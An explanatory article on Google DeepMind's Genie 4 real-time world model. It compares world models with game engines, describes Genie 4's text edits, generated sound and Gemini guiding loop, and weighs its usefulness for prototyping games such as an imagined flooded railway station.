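# Genie 4 and AI-generated worlds in video game development

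## How a world model differs from a game engine

Genie 4 is a world model from Google DeepMind. A world model is an AI model that generates the next moments of a scene from what came before and what the user does. Genie 4 does this in real time, so a user can walk through a scene and change it while it runs. It also generates sound.

Video games usually run on a game engine, such as Unity or Unreal, which stores a game's objects and rules, updates them many times a second and draws the result. A world model can look much like an engine on screen, since in both the player holds down a key and the view moves forward. When Google released Genie 4 in October 2026, 刘 (2026) reported in *谷歌Genie 4来了，“一句话生成世界”更近了* that game developers were already using it to try out ideas before writing any engine code, and asked whether games would still need engines. The answer depends a good deal on how each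 system turns a key press into a picture.

### One tick of a game engine

Every game engine runs a loop. The simplest version, described in the *Game Loop* chapter of *Game Programming Patterns*, has three steps: process the player's input, update the game, and draw it. Programmers call each turn of the loop a "tick" or a "frame", though "frame" also means the still image that the turn produces. The loop keeps running without input, so animations keep playing and monsters keep attacking even if nobody touches the controls. At 60 frames a second, each turn has about 16 milliseconds to finish.

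The update step works on the game state, the stored facts of the game at one moment, such as positions, health, inventory and which doors are locked. *From Pixels to States* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the action game *Black Myth: Wukong*. When a player presses the attack key, the engine first checks the character's stamina, whether the attack is ready to use again, and whether the boss's position and current movement leave it open to a hit. The combat rules then determine the outcome, which might be a miss, some damage or a new phase of the fight. The engine draws the coming frames only after this, from the updated state.

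People write those rules by hand. According to *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines* (Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues, 2024), the state in the classic shooter DOOM is the contents of the program's memory, the observation is the pixels on the screen, and the drawing code maps the state to the observation. That mapping loses information, since a corridor can look the same whether or not the door behind the player is locked, while the memory records whether it is.

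A game engine draws the picture last, so the picture can be slightly wrong without affecting what happens next. Drawing often falls between two updates, and the engine then has to estimate where objects are. Game Programming Patterns gives the example of a bullet 20 pixels from the left edge, moving 400 pixels per update. Halfway to the next update, the engine draws it at 220. If the bullet turns out to have hit a wall on the way, the drawn position was wrong for a few milliseconds. The error doesn't carry over, because the next update starts from the stored position rather than the drawn one.

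If the amount of game time each update covers varies with the computer's speed, rounding errors add up differently, and the same bullet can end up in different places on two players' machines. A game engine can avoid this by updating in fixed time steps and drawing whenever there is time. Fixed steps also help keep the game deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same result. A programmer who finds the inputs that caused a bug can then reproduce it.

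### One step of a world model

A Genie-style world model predicts the next frame or short run of frames from the recent frames and the user's latest action. It shows the new frames and adds them to the input for the next prediction, with no separate update step.

The first Genie is the easiest to follow because *Genie* (Bruce, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) describes its design in full. The player supplies a starting image, which a tokenizer compresses into a grid of discrete codes, or tokens. The player then picks one of eight actions. A dynamics model uses the tokens and the action to predict the tokens of the next frame. The tokenizer turns these back into pixels, and the player picks another action.

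The model's training data did not label the eight actions. It consisted of internet videos of people playing games, which show the screen but not the buttons pressed. The researchers therefore trained a third component to compress the change between each pair of neighbouring frames into one of eight codes. A decoder then had to rebuild the later frame using only the earlier frames and that code. It could do this well only if the code captured what had changed, which in a game is largely the player's move. During play, the user chooses the code directly. Bruce and colleagues compare working out what each code does to learning the buttons on a new controller.

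Researchers call this autoregressive generation, meaning that each output becomes part of the input for the next. Language models write text the same way, a piece of a word at a time. Jack Parker-Holder, who leads the Genie research, drew the parallel in heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs*, calling Genie "more of a language model than a classic video model". An ordinary video generator makes the whole clip at once, so it can't react to keys the user presses while watching.

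In the notation of Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *The Past Frames the Future*, a survey of the field, the model treats a whole session as a chain of predictions:

$$p(y_{1:N} \mid c, a_{1:N}) = \prod_{n=1}^{N} p(y_n \mid y_{<n}, a_{\le n}, c)$$

Here $y_n$ is the next frame or group of frames, $y_{<n}$ is everything generated before it, $a_{\le n}$ is every action up to now, and $c$ is the fixed guidance, such as the text prompt. The formula has no terms for health, inventory or locked doors, so these can affect $y_n$ only through the earlier frames, the actions or the prompt.

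Many newer world models make each frame by diffusion, which starts from random noise and cleans it up over several passes. GameNGen, the DOOM model by Valevski and colleagues, takes four passes of 10 milliseconds each and another 10 milliseconds to produce the pixels, so it runs at 20 frames a second on a single Google AI chip. Like the first Genie, these models generate each new frame from earlier frames and the player's actions.

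### The rolling window, and the picture as record

The formula lets each prediction draw on the entire past, but in practice that takes too much memory and time. *WorldKV* (Yi, Kim et al., 2026) examined two models in which one frame takes up between 880 and 1,560 tokens, and a minute of play runs to hundreds of thousands. The larger model stores over 200 gigabytes of intermediate results for that minute, more than a top-end AI chip can hold. As the history grows over the same minute, the model slows from 8.87 frames a second to 3.61.

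Designers therefore usually give the model a rolling window of recent frames to draw on when it generates the next one. In the formula, the last $W$ units replace $y_{<n}$. As a new frame enters the window, the oldest drops out.

Yi and colleagues measured the effect of the window by moving the camera through 60 scenes along paths that returned to an earlier viewpoint. Their smaller model, Matrix-Game 2.0, normally works with a window of six compressed frames. When given its whole history, it reproduced the earlier view better on all four measures of image similarity, but its speed fell from about 19 frames a second to about 8, which was too slow.

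A short window does little harm to the look of the next frame. Valevski and colleagues trained versions of GameNGen with windows of 1 to 64 frames and found large gains at first, then very small ones. Even 64 frames is only a little over three seconds of DOOM. A short window does more harm to the parts of the world that have left the screen. Oasis, a 2024 imitation of Minecraft, generates each frame from the one before, and a frame full of blue sky contains no information about the house below it. A player who looks straight up at the sky or down at the ground comes back to a new world, as Willison noted in *Genie 2*.

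Li and colleagues find that most current world models keep no state apart from a window of recent observations, so the picture is the main record of what has happened. Chen and colleagues give the example of a player who opens a door or moves an object and then walks away. Once that moment has left the window, it may no longer affect what the model draws. Other facts never appear in the picture at all. The same sword stroke kills one enemy and only wounds another, depending on how much health each has left, and a model that learns from pixels has to predict the result without that information.

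GameNGen keeps count of health and ammunition for much longer than three seconds, which makes it look like a counterexample. But this is probably in large part because DOOM shows those numbers in a bar at the bottom of the screen, so the model can copy them from one frame to the next. In the model's best-known result, ten people compared short clips of the real game and the simulation side by side, and picked out the real one only 58 to 60 percent of the time. This is strong evidence that the pictures are realistic but weak evidence that the model keeps track of the game's state, because a clip of three seconds or less gives a viewer almost no chance to notice a door that has changed while out of the player's view. The researchers, who knew where to look, could often tell the simulation from the real game within a few seconds of play.

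Some models get around the window by carrying forward a compressed summary of the past, and others store old frames and fetch the ones that match the current viewpoint. *Matrix-Game 4.0* (2026) goes further and puts an engine back in. Ordinary code tracks health, inventory and objects out of view, while the video model draws the result. Google's line has taken the opposite approach. In *Genie 3*, Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) report that the model's worlds stay consistent without any explicit 3D representation, and that this consistency emerged from training.

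### From Genie to Project Genie

The first Genie, from February 2024, made two-dimensional worlds in the style of platform games, where a character runs and jumps across a side view. Bruce and colleagues trained it on 30,000 hours of gameplay video at a resolution of 160 by 90 pixels. It could start from a photograph or a simple sketch, which was new, but its context window covered only 16 frames and it produced about one frame a second, so it could not be used to play a game. Genie 2 followed on 4 December 2024 with three-dimensional worlds, which a user entered from a single image and controlled with keyboard and mouse. Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues (2024) reported in *Genie 2* that worlds stayed consistent for up to a minute, though most of their examples ran for 10 to 20 seconds. The full model that produced those examples did not run in real time, but a faster version with poorer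 image quality did. Genie 2's stated purpose was mainly to train AI agents in varied surroundings, and secondarily to help with quick prototyping.

Genie 3, announced on 5 August 2025, was the first Genie model to combine live play with high-definition video. It ran at 24 frames a second in 720p, the lower of the two common high-definition formats. Users could create a world with a text prompt, then type further text to change the weather or add a character. Parker-Holder and Fruchter put its visual memory at up to one minute and its overall consistency at a few minutes. TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind's Genie 3* puts Genie 2's memory at about ten seconds. Genie 3 users could do little beyond moving around, several independent characters in one scene were hard to simulate, and legible writing often appeared only if the prompt supplied it. The worlds were also silent. At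 the time of Google's 2026 developer conference, heise online still listed ambient sound among the features out of reach. Genie 4 is Google's first live world model to generate its own sound.

For about its first five months, only a small group of academics and creators could use Genie 3. On 29 January 2026, Google opened Project Genie, a web app built on it, to adult subscribers to its AI Ultra plan in the United States. *Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026) describes how the app works. The user types a description or uploads an image, adjusts a still preview of the world, chooses a first-person or third-person view, and steps in. Each world lasted 60 seconds, and the app lacked the feature for changing a world by text during a visit. Controls sometimes lagged. The user could download a video of the visit, but a game engine cannot load that video as a scene.

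### The stages of making a game

Whether any of this is useful to a studio depends on which stage of development its game is in. Unity's *The games production cycle* notes that the industry has no agreed list of stages, and uses four. Gamesbrief's *From concept to launch and beyond* (2019) has five, and City, University of London's *Game Development 101* has seven. The lists divide the process at different points but cover much the same work, which can be described in five stages: concept, prototype, production, testing and live operation.

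The concept phase covers the idea and the pitch. Gamesbrief notes that it can be short for an independent developer who answers to nobody, and long for a studio that has to show a funder real progress. A prototype is a rough playable version built to answer a design question before full production begins, such as whether swinging across a canyon on a rope is fun. Unity and Gamesbrief both include prototyping in an earlier phase, but it deserves its own name because a prototype can be discarded once it has answered its question.

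During production, the team builds the code, levels, characters and sound of the game that people will buy. Each person's work has to persist so that someone else can change it later. Testing continues throughout production and, in Unity's description, also makes up a large part of the next phase, when the team looks for faults and polishes the art and sound before release. Determinism matters for testing because a tester's report of a fault is much more useful if a programmer can reproduce it.

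Live operation begins at release and includes patches, updates and customer service. For games that run as a continuing service, it also includes events and an in-game economy. Unity says live operation is often as demanding as the original development. A player who earns a sword in March expects to still have it in June, so the game state has to persist across every session and update.

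## What Genie 4 generates and how users steer it

Genie 4 turns a description or a picture into a 720p scene with sound. The user can walk through the scene and change it by typing while it runs. Google released the model in three steps over about three weeks.

DeepMind's launch post, *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026), announced the model on 27 October 2026. Only testers Google had selected could use it then, and everyone else could join a waiting list. On 18 November, *Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026) announced access for eligible AI Ultra subscribers through a new version of Project Genie, the web app that had run on Genie 3. A day later, Google extended access to developers through the Gemini API, which lets programmers call Google's models from their own software (*Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API*, 2026). Developers can therefore build different programs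 around the generated world instead of having to use the app as Google designed it, as subscribers do.

### Prompts, keys and text edits

A session, one continuous run of a generated world, starts from a text description and, optionally, a reference image. Descriptions can be specific. Popular AI (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through*, notes that Google's prompt for a motorcycle ride through Hong Kong specified a male rider without a helmet. The model generates whatever the prompt leaves out, such as the shop signs, the other traffic and the street noise. In a game engine, a person or a program has to add each of these before the player can see or hear it.

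Once the scene is running, the user moves and turns the camera with ordinary controls. The first version of Project Genie used the W, A, S and D keys for movement, as in most PC games, and the arrow keys for looking around. These key presses serve the same purpose as the first Genie's eight action codes.

The user can also type instructions during the session to change the weather, add a person or an object, move the camera or set off an event. Genie 3 could already make some of these text edits. *Keynote #9 Genie 3*, the abstract of a talk at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, calls the feature "promptable world events" and lists modelling counterfactuals as one use. For example, a user could compare the same scene in sunshine and in a storm. Project Genie lacked text edits when it opened in January, but Rivas and Kumar list live editing among the features of the November version.

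A key press has a narrow meaning that stays the same throughout the session. A text edit can mean almost anything, and the model has to work out which parts of the scene it applies to. 雷峰网's *拉爆游戏引擎？*, a technical analysis from a Chinese technology news site, describes each new stretch of a Genie 4 world as depending on the frames so far, the user's actions and the text in force at that moment. In the notation used earlier for world models in general, that amounts to

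$$p(y_n \mid y_{<n}, a_{\le n}, c_n)$$

The only change is the small $n$ on $c$, which means the guidance text can now differ at every step instead of staying the same for the whole session. Google has not published a formula for Genie 4, so this one only illustrates the idea and may not match how the model works internally.

Three difficulties follow from that small $n$. The first is that an edit can only affect later frames, because the model has no time to regenerate the frames the user has already seen and must continue from them. If the user types "heavy snow" during a summer street scene, the model has to generate a believable transition from the last dry frame to a snow-covered one.

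An edit can also change parts of the picture that should stay the same. Adding a dog to a scene in a game engine creates one new record and leaves the others unchanged. Genie 4 generates the whole picture again for every frame, so the shopfront behind the dog stays the same only if the model reproduces it. Popular AI reports that Google's page for the model lists complex edits among the situations in which objects and details can drift.

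It is also unclear how long an instruction's effect should last. "It starts to rain" and "A car horn sounds" both describe a moment, but the user probably expects the rain to continue and the horn to stop. An engine programmer would set a duration for each. With a text edit, the model has to infer the duration from the words.

### Sound

Genie 4 generates background noise, music and speech. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* that the model adds background noise to suit the scene, even if the user doesn't describe any. Characters can talk to each other or respond to things happening around them, and their speech changes with the scene. Users can edit both the sound and the picture with text.

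Hang Qi, a research engineer on Genie 4 who co-wrote the launch post, says a single model predicts the picture and sound jointly. Each $y_n$ in the formula therefore stands for the next stretch of both picture and sound.

The alternative, generating silent video and having a second model add the soundtrack, is harder to do live. A crash has to sound at the moment of contact, and a warning shout has to come before the crash. 雷峰网 notes that if picture and sound run at different rhythms, the system has to pass timing information between them to keep them in sync. A soundtrack model also can't start on a frame until that frame exists, which adds to the delay. A model that predicts both at once doesn't have to pass data to a second model. It may also let sound influence the picture. If the model feeds its own sound back in, as Genie-style models do with their frames, a bang behind the player could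 make people on screen turn their heads a moment later.

In a game engine, a sound designer makes or records a file, and a rule plays it whenever a certain event occurs, such as a boot touching gravel. The file stays in the project, so the designer can replace it or turn it down for the whole game at once. Genie 4 instead generates the crunch of the gravel in the same prediction as the image of the boot. This saves a lot of work in a rough first version, when nobody has recorded any sounds yet.

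### The guiding model

Two other Google models support Genie 4. One is Gemini Omni, which generates and edits video and other media. Gangwar reports that Genie 4 builds on Omni, and that Google says Omni "anchors" the simulation in real-world appearance and behaviour. This could mean that Genie 4 started from Omni's trained network, that it learned from Omni's output, or that Omni does some of the work during a session.

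The role of the other model is clearer. Gemini 3.8 Flash acts as the guiding model, and it works in a loop:

1. It takes the goal in the user's prompt and splits it into smaller steps.
2. It prompts Genie 4 with the first step.
3. It watches the frames that Genie 4 produces and checks whether the step has happened.
4. If it has, the guiding model moves on to the next step. If it hasn't, or if the user has typed something that changes the situation, it revises the plan.

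A world model has no obvious place to keep a plan, because a frame shows what is happening but not what is supposed to happen half a minute later. The guiding model can keep the remaining steps as text, so they aren't lost when old frames are dropped. The text preserves only the plan, so Genie 4 still has to preserve the appearance of the room.

Google had already connected an AI agent, called SIMA, to a world model in early experiments with Genie 3. SIMA received a task and tried to carry it out by moving around in the generated world, much as a human player would. Genie 3 simulated the results of SIMA's actions but had no part in planning the task. In the new arrangement, the guiding model can change the world itself, for example by having somebody open a door from the other side.

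Tejas Kulkarni, a research director at Google, called this sort of combination "hybrid world models" at a press briefing, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Google's Genie 4 World Model Adds Audio, More Realistic Worlds* (2026). He said people will increasingly see "a combination of Gemini writing code and text", which Genie takes in and simulates in real time. The guiding model in the launch version seems to handle the text part. The code could matter more for games, because a few lines of code can keep an exact count of a player's health for as long as the program runs. Matrix-Game 4.0 already divides the work in roughly this way.

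The two models also have to work at different speeds, because Genie 4 must produce frames continuously while Gemini needs time to read them and write an instruction. Waiting for each instruction would freeze the world, but if Genie 4 doesn't wait, the instruction can arrive too late. 雷峰网 gives the example of a motorcycle approaching a junction. Gemini sees a red light and sends an instruction to slow down, but the motorcycle has kept moving. At 50 kilometres an hour it covers about 14 metres in a second, which could put it in the middle of the junction. One remedy would be to attach a time and a condition to each instruction, such as "only if the rider has not yet reached the line", and discard it if the condition no longer holds. Google has not described how it handles this.

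### A kitchen fire, step by step

Suppose a user walking around a restaurant kitchen types that a stove catches fire, smoke spreads, the sprinklers start and the people react. The guiding model could split this into four steps, each with something to look for in the frames. The wording below is only an illustration.

| Step | Instruction to Genie 4 | Evidence in the frames |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A pan on the stove catches fire | Flames above the stove |
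| 2 | Smoke rises and spreads through the room | Haze near the ceiling, far wall harder to see |
| 3 | The ceiling sprinklers start | Falling water, wet surfaces |
| 4 | The cooks react | People turn, shout and move to the exit |

After the guiding model sends the first instruction, Genie 4 generates flames and crackling sounds in the next frames while the user keeps walking and looking around. Once the flames are visible, the guiding model sends the instruction about smoke. If no smoke appears, it can reword the instruction and resend it. The order matters because sprinklers that start before there is any smoke would look absurd. With a single long prompt, Genie 4 would have to get the order right on its own.

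Now suppose that during the second step the user types "a cook puts a lid on the pan". With the fire out, the smoke should thin, the sprinklers should stay off, and the cooks should look relieved rather than run. The guiding model therefore has to replace the last two steps of its plan. Gangwar describes this kind of replanning after an unplanned change as one of Gemini's functions.

The check in each step depends on what the frames show. If the user turns to face the dining room just as the cook reaches for the lid, the frames won't show whether the fire on the stove is out. 雷峰网 suggests that a guiding model should be able to mark a step as in progress, done, failed or unconfirmed, and wait for better evidence when a step is unconfirmed. Google has not said whether Gemini 3.8 Flash does anything like this.

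A deeper problem is that the sprinklers in the Genie 4 version start because an instruction specified it. Gemini then detects water in the frames and marks the step complete. 雷峰网 calls this a risk of self-confirmation, because the text describing success helps produce the images that the guiding model uses as proof. In a game engine, a programmer could write a rule that each sprinkler starts when the air around it reaches 68 degrees. A small fire in a far corner would then not trigger them, and the player could discover this by experiment.

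None of this does much harm for a designer who wants to see how a kitchen fire might feel. The water appears when it suits the scene, as it would in a film. The same behavior would be a serious fault in a firefighting game, where the player's choices are supposed to decide whether the sprinklers start.

### The launch demonstrations

Google's demonstrations fall into two groups. Some are scenes to look at and move through, and the others show robots carrying out tasks.

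One scene, a motorcycle ride through Hong Kong, shows that Genie 4 can generate new buildings and vehicles quickly enough to keep up with a camera moving through a dense city. It is weaker evidence of control over details, because viewers reported that the rider later had a helmet. Another video follows a dragon around a castle, which shows that the model isn't limited to realistic subjects.

A third scene shows a Japanese railway platform full of moving passengers. This is probably the clearest visible advance for games, since Genie 3 had trouble with several independent characters in one place. The passengers move believably as a crowd. It is harder to tell whether each one remains the same person after passing behind a pillar, and Popular AI warns that another plausible commuter can easily replace the original.

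Google also shows collisions, falling objects and a bursting watermelon, and says the model can simulate aerodynamics. The watermelon looks right, but viewers have only a rough idea of how one should burst, so many wrong results would also look right. Popular AI distinguishes physical plausibility from physical accuracy, and says accuracy would require mass, force and momentum to behave consistently over hundreds of variations. Many games need only plausibility, but a billiards or racing game needs the player's input to affect the result in the same way every time.

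In the most elaborate robot demonstration, a simulated humanoid robot called Apollo plays checkers. A different Gemini model, Gemini 4 Argon, breaks the task into steps and sends them to Genie 4 as what Google calls "interleaved text captions", short pieces of text that arrive between stretches of generated video. Argon doesn't have to decide the whole sequence in advance, so it can base each caption on what has happened so far.

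Checkers is a good task because the board is a visible record of the game. When the robot has picked up a piece and a new caption specifies where to put it, Genie 4 has to maintain the grip, move the arm and that piece, and keep every other piece still. The demonstration shows that a series of captions can direct a task with many dependent steps, but not that Genie 4 has learned the rules of checkers. 雷峰网 suggests adding a separate program to check that each move is legal and decide who has won, as a game engine's rules would.

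Another demonstration shows a UR5, a common industrial robot arm, using a pipette on a laboratory plate with rows of small wells. The arm lowers the pipette to a well, releases liquid, and rises again. All of this can look perfect even if no liquid went into the well, because the amount is tiny and the tip may hide it.

雷峰网 proposes a simple test for this case, which is to start the same scene twice and aim the pipette at the well in one run and slightly to the side in the other. If both runs end with liquid in the well, the world model has learned what pipetting looks like but not how the result depends on the aim. A robot practising in such a world would never learn that its aim was bad. The same test would work for a sword or a basketball in a game.

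Google says it shortened the demonstration sequences. The videos are good evidence of what Genie 4 can produce, but not of how often it does so. A viewer can't tell from them how long a session ran before something went wrong, and the cuts may also have removed waiting time between an instruction and its effect.

### What Google has and has not disclosed

Google has disclosed Genie 4's resolution, the kinds of sound it generates, the range of text edits and the roles of the Gemini models. Google calls Genie 4 an early, experimental model and lists complex interactions and spatial accuracy among the unsolved problems. It adds SynthID, an invisible watermark that identifies AI-generated content, to everything the model produces.

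Gangwar reports that Genie 4 keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, double Genie 3's limit. But Google had already said that Genie 3 stayed consistent overall for a few minutes, and its one-minute limit applied only to visual memory. The doubling therefore probably refers to visual memory, or to the 60-second visits in the first Project Genie, rather than to overall consistency.

Google has said much less about how Genie 4 works. It has not published the architecture, the training data or the number of parameters, the usual measure of a model's size. It also has not explained how the interleaved captions enter the network. Outsiders could study the first Genie's design in its paper, but they cannot do so for Genie 4.

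The most important unknown about Genie 4's architecture is whether the model keeps a structured record of which objects exist, where they are and what has happened to them. 雷峰网 describes one design that uses such a record to guide the picture, and another, as in a plain Genie-style model, that leaves all knowledge of objects implicit in the visual tokens. A structured record would bring Genie 4 closer to a game engine. Google reported that Genie 3 had no explicit 3D representation, so the implicit design is the likelier guess for its successor. Popular AI cautions that visible mistakes in the demonstrations don't settle the question, since a model with some internal map of the scene could still draw it wrongly.

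Google has also published no benchmark that others could repeat, such as a set of collisions with measured results to compare with the model's. Popular AI suggests tests that don't require knowing how the model works internally, such as putting an object behind a wall, walking away and coming back, or having a character pick something up, put it down and return to it after several other actions. It would be important to count every run, including the bad ones. In October only Google and its chosen testers could have run these tests, but since 19 November developers with access to the API have been able to as well.

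## The case for Genie 4 as a prototyping tool

Google had some game developers test Genie 4 before the API opened. According to 刘's summary of the feedback Google released at launch, they turned early ideas into places they could explore. They tried out visual styles, materials and interactions by typing, before writing any engine code.

Prototyping is the most modest use claimed for Genie 4 in games. The finished game still runs on an engine, and the world model only helps early on, when a team has an idea but hasn't built anything yet. A team that wants to know how it feels to walk through a flooded ballroom normally has to build a room, then add water, lights and a camera that follows the mouse. With Genie 4, someone can type a description and walk through a version of the room, so the team loses very little work if the idea turns out to be dull.

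### Who has used it for games

刘 doesn't name these developers, their studios or their games. Google thanks its testers on its Genie 4 page but doesn't name them either.

The other accounts also rely on Google. In Google's *Ask a Techspert*, an interview about earlier versions of Genie, the researcher Shlomi Fruchter says early testers were using it to explore game ideas that excited them. gen-ai.news' *Google's next Genie AI model generates more realistic experiences* (2026), a summary of a report in The Verge, lists early game prototyping, planning film shots and training robots among the uses Google proposes for Genie 4. Neither 刘 nor gen-ai.news describes a case in which a developer used Genie to settle a design question.

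The claim is still plausible, since a tester needs only a prompt and a free hour to do what Google describes. But it covers only what people tried, not how many of them kept using Genie 4 after the first week or whether a session ever changed a game.

Google doesn't emphasize games much. Its page for the model lists filmmaking, interactive learning, spatial design, "playful exploration" and training AI agents as future applications, but doesn't mention game development. Some of the sample prompts include instructions to avoid the look of a video game. One exception is a first-person ski run, where the prompt specifies arrows, route markers and coin-like targets on top of a realistic mountain. A designer could use it to see whether floating coins spoil the view. However, the prompt only describes how the coins look and leaves out what should happen when the skier reaches one.

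Alexandre Moufarek, the product lead for Project Genie, was also cautious at the 2026 Game Developers Conference, when the app still ran on Genie 3. In *We're Not at All in a Stage Where We Can Just Make...*, Carcasole (2026) reports that Moufarek didn't think anyone could yet "make a game with it" but thought developers should "play around" with it. Moufarek also said that DeepMind was more interested in artificial general intelligence and in building worlds for AI agents to explore. Prototyping may therefore be a side benefit of research with a different goal.

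### A flooding railway station

Suppose a designer has an idea for a game set in a railway station during a flood. The player is the last member of staff on duty. Water is coming up through the drains, several passengers are stuck on the far platform, and the footbridge is the only dry way out. The designer has two paragraphs of notes and wants to know whether the idea is worth a month of work.

One of Google's sample prompts, for a crowded rural Japanese station in the 1980s, would be a good starting point. It runs to about 150 words and covers the film grain, the summer haze and the inspector's uniform. The instruction to put the red train close to the camera appears four times, which suggests that including it once didn't always work. The designer will probably need several attempts to get the opening view right.

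The designer could start with a nearly dry station and type in the flood one step at a time, with the water reaching the platform edge, then the lights failing, then somebody shouting from the other side. Signs need more planning, because Genie 4, like Genie 3, often generates legible writing only if the opening description includes it. The wording of any signs that direct players to the footbridge therefore has to be in that description.

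Press reports from the launch put the limit on exploring a world at about two minutes, while Google's page for the model lists "around a minute" of continuous interaction, so it makes sense to plan each session around one question.

| Design question | Can a session answer it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mood: is the rising water frightening? | Yes | People can see and hear it and react |
| Scale: does the far platform feel a long way off? | Yes, as an impression | The view changes as they walk, but nobody can measure it |
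| Camera: through the character's eyes or from behind? | Yes | The designer can try both |
| Sound: should there be music? | Yes | The designer can ask for it or leave it out |
| Exploration: do people want to go down the flooded stairs? | Yes, as a first reaction | The designer can watch where they go |
| Interaction: do people see that a floating bench could be a bridge? | Partly | A session can show the idea but can't test it as a rule |
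| Jumping: how wide should the gap between two benches be? | No | The gap has no set width and the jump has no set length |
| Difficulty: how fast should the water rise? | No | The designer has no exact speed to adjust |
| Economy: how many sandbags should the player get? | No | No stored count goes down when the player uses one |
| Long-term interest: is the tenth hour fun? | No | The session ends after a minute or two |

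A session probably helps most with mood and camera, because they are hard to judge from a written description. Clear green water and brown water full of newspapers suggest different games, and the designer can see both within minutes. The camera also affects how the flood works as a threat. In first person, knee-deep brown water hides the edge of the platform, which could be frightening or just annoying, while a camera behind the character always lets the player see how deep the character is standing.

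The same experiment in Genie 3 would have had no sound. The designer might want a recorded announcement that keeps apologising for a delay while the water rises. Google says it is still working on audio accuracy, but even a rough version would show whether the joke works.

The designer could test whether the place invites exploration by running a think-aloud study, in which colleagues take the controls and say what they are thinking. If a colleague stops at the top of the stairs in the station and asks what is down there, that suggests the place makes people want to explore. *From Prompts to Worlds* (2026) describes a think-aloud study with Marble, a system that generates 3D environments from text. After about ten minutes of questions and a short tutorial, each participant spent 30 to 45 minutes creating a world of their choice, walking around it and commenting on the result.

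Nobody has designed what is at the bottom of the stairs. Genie 4 generates it when the colleague gets there. The session can therefore show that the stairs attract people, but not much about whether the finished game would reward them for going down.

Comparing two layouts is harder still. *Reflection at Design Actualization (RDA)* (2026), a paper on game-making as a research method, cites a study in which Gómez-Maureira and colleagues built four versions of an exploration game to see how patterns in level design relate to curiosity. Such a comparison works best if the versions differ only where the researchers intended. Two generated stations will also differ in many accidental ways. If the designer's colleagues explore the second station more, the cause could be the open gate the designer requested or an accidental difference, such as a warm light.

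"Interactions" is the vaguest item in Google's account of what its testers tried. A session can show a character pushing a floating bench across the tracks, which lets the designer check early whether people understand the idea without an explanation. But the designer can't set how heavy the bench is or how many people it holds, and so can't use the session to test whether bridge-building would make a good puzzle.

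The same problem is worse for anything that depends on timing. When Google announced Genie 3, PC Gamer noted that designers work hard to find the exact settings that make a parry (a block timed against an attack) feel good, and doubted that a generated world could offer that control. The equivalent in the station is the jump between benches. In an engine, the character might jump 2.5 metres across a gap of 2.3. If players keep falling in, the designer moves one bench ten centimetres closer and asks them to try again. In Genie 4, a successful jump shows only that the model generated a successful landing that time.

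Even ten-hour sessions would not solve the problem in the last row of the table, because the designer would also need the flood, sandbags and passengers to behave the same way throughout. People get bored with a game once they have learned its rules and nothing new comes of them, and a designer can't find out when that happens in a world without fixed rules.

### What the designer has afterwards

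The designer is left with some recordings, the prompts, perhaps a reference image, and notes. Google's watermark on the recordings could matter if the studio later wants to put a clip in a trailer.

The notes may well be more useful than the recordings, because they can cover points a team could easily argue about for a week. They might record that the team wants brown water, a camera behind the character and no music, that the announcements should stay, and that everybody went to the ticket office first.

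The designer doesn't have a level, or anything else the team could open in an engine and keep working on. If the project goes ahead, the team has to draw a floor plan with real measurements and build platforms and stairs that a character can stand on. It has to program the rising water, and passengers who each have a position and a reason to move. It also has to make the sounds, set up the lights and camera, and write every rule. An artist can use stills from the recordings as a guide to the look, but running the same prompt again would probably produce a different station.

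Studios often throw prototypes away, so ending up without a level isn't a decisive objection to Genie 4. But a team usually keeps some exact numbers from a discarded engine prototype. If the team found that players panic when the water rises five centimetres every ten seconds, it can use that figure in the real game. A Genie 4 session gives the team impressions, which somebody still has to translate into numbers.

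The recordings can also mislead people because they look so good. A publisher who sees a minute of photorealistic flooding may think half the game exists, a mistake they are unlikely to make with a prototype made of grey boxes.

### Block levels, concept art and coding agents

Designers can already test a space with little effort by building it in an engine from plain, untextured blocks and walking a character through it. Developers call this whiteboxing or greyboxing. For the station, this means a few long boxes for the platforms, ramps for the stairs and a flat surface for the water. The result looks crude, but every distance is exact and the level stays the same until somebody changes it. The team can also replace the blocks with finished art later, so the work may carry over into production.

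Designers can also build a prototype from an existing game. *Reflection at Design Actualization (RDA)* describes researchers who built a small level by modifying *The Witcher 3*, a large fantasy role-playing game. The designer of the station could likewise modify a game that already has swimming and rising water. This would give the prototype real rules, though those rules would limit the design.

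Blocks are worst at conveying mood, so teams use concept art for that. An artist can paint the flooded station and decide exactly where each lamp goes, and the whole team can look at the same picture a month later. But a painting can't show what it is like to turn around and find that the water has cut off the stairs.

Of the three alternatives, concept art is the closest to Genie 4, and the two work well together. One of Google's sample prompts starts from an illustration of a city street and asks for a world that keeps the drawing style while the camera turns into side streets. An artist could paint one view of the station and use Genie 4 to test whether the style still works from other angles. The team would keep the painting as its record.

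A newer tool, the AI coding agent, is Genie 4's strongest rival for prototyping. It is a language model that writes a program from a written request, runs it and corrects its own mistakes. The designer could ask for a station made of blocks in which the water rises five centimetres every ten seconds, the character slows down once the water is above the knee, and a sandbag holds the water back at one doorway for half a minute. The agent would produce a small game with real rules. If the water rises too fast, the designer changes five centimetres to three and plays again. The designer could test jumping, difficulty and most of the economy this way. Testing the tenth hour of play would still require building much more of the game.

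There is good evidence that game developers use AI for code. In *Generative AI in Game Design*, a 2025 survey, 73.8 percent of participants said they used generative AI for programming. Only ideation, at 90.5 percent, and making assets such as concept art, at 83.3 percent, were more common. Just 28.6 percent used it to generate levels, and 11.9 percent for testing. These percentages all fit a sample of 42 people, so the survey was probably small, and it measured use of the tools, not the quality of the results. PC Gamer was scathing about Genie 3 but included quickly coded tests of game mechanics among the things generative AI had proved useful for.

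Companies and researchers have since moved towards generating whole playable scenes. Carcasole reports that Unity is developing tools to produce complete games from prompts, and doubts that anybody would want to play a game made entirely by AI. That matters much less for a prototype, which developers build only to answer a question. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a research survey, cites an evaluation called Mage, which scores game scenes that language models have written as working programs. According to its title, Mage goes "beyond compile-pass rate", meaning it considers more than whether the program builds without errors. This matters because a flood program can run without errors and still let the water pass through a closed door, or drown the player in the first ten seconds.

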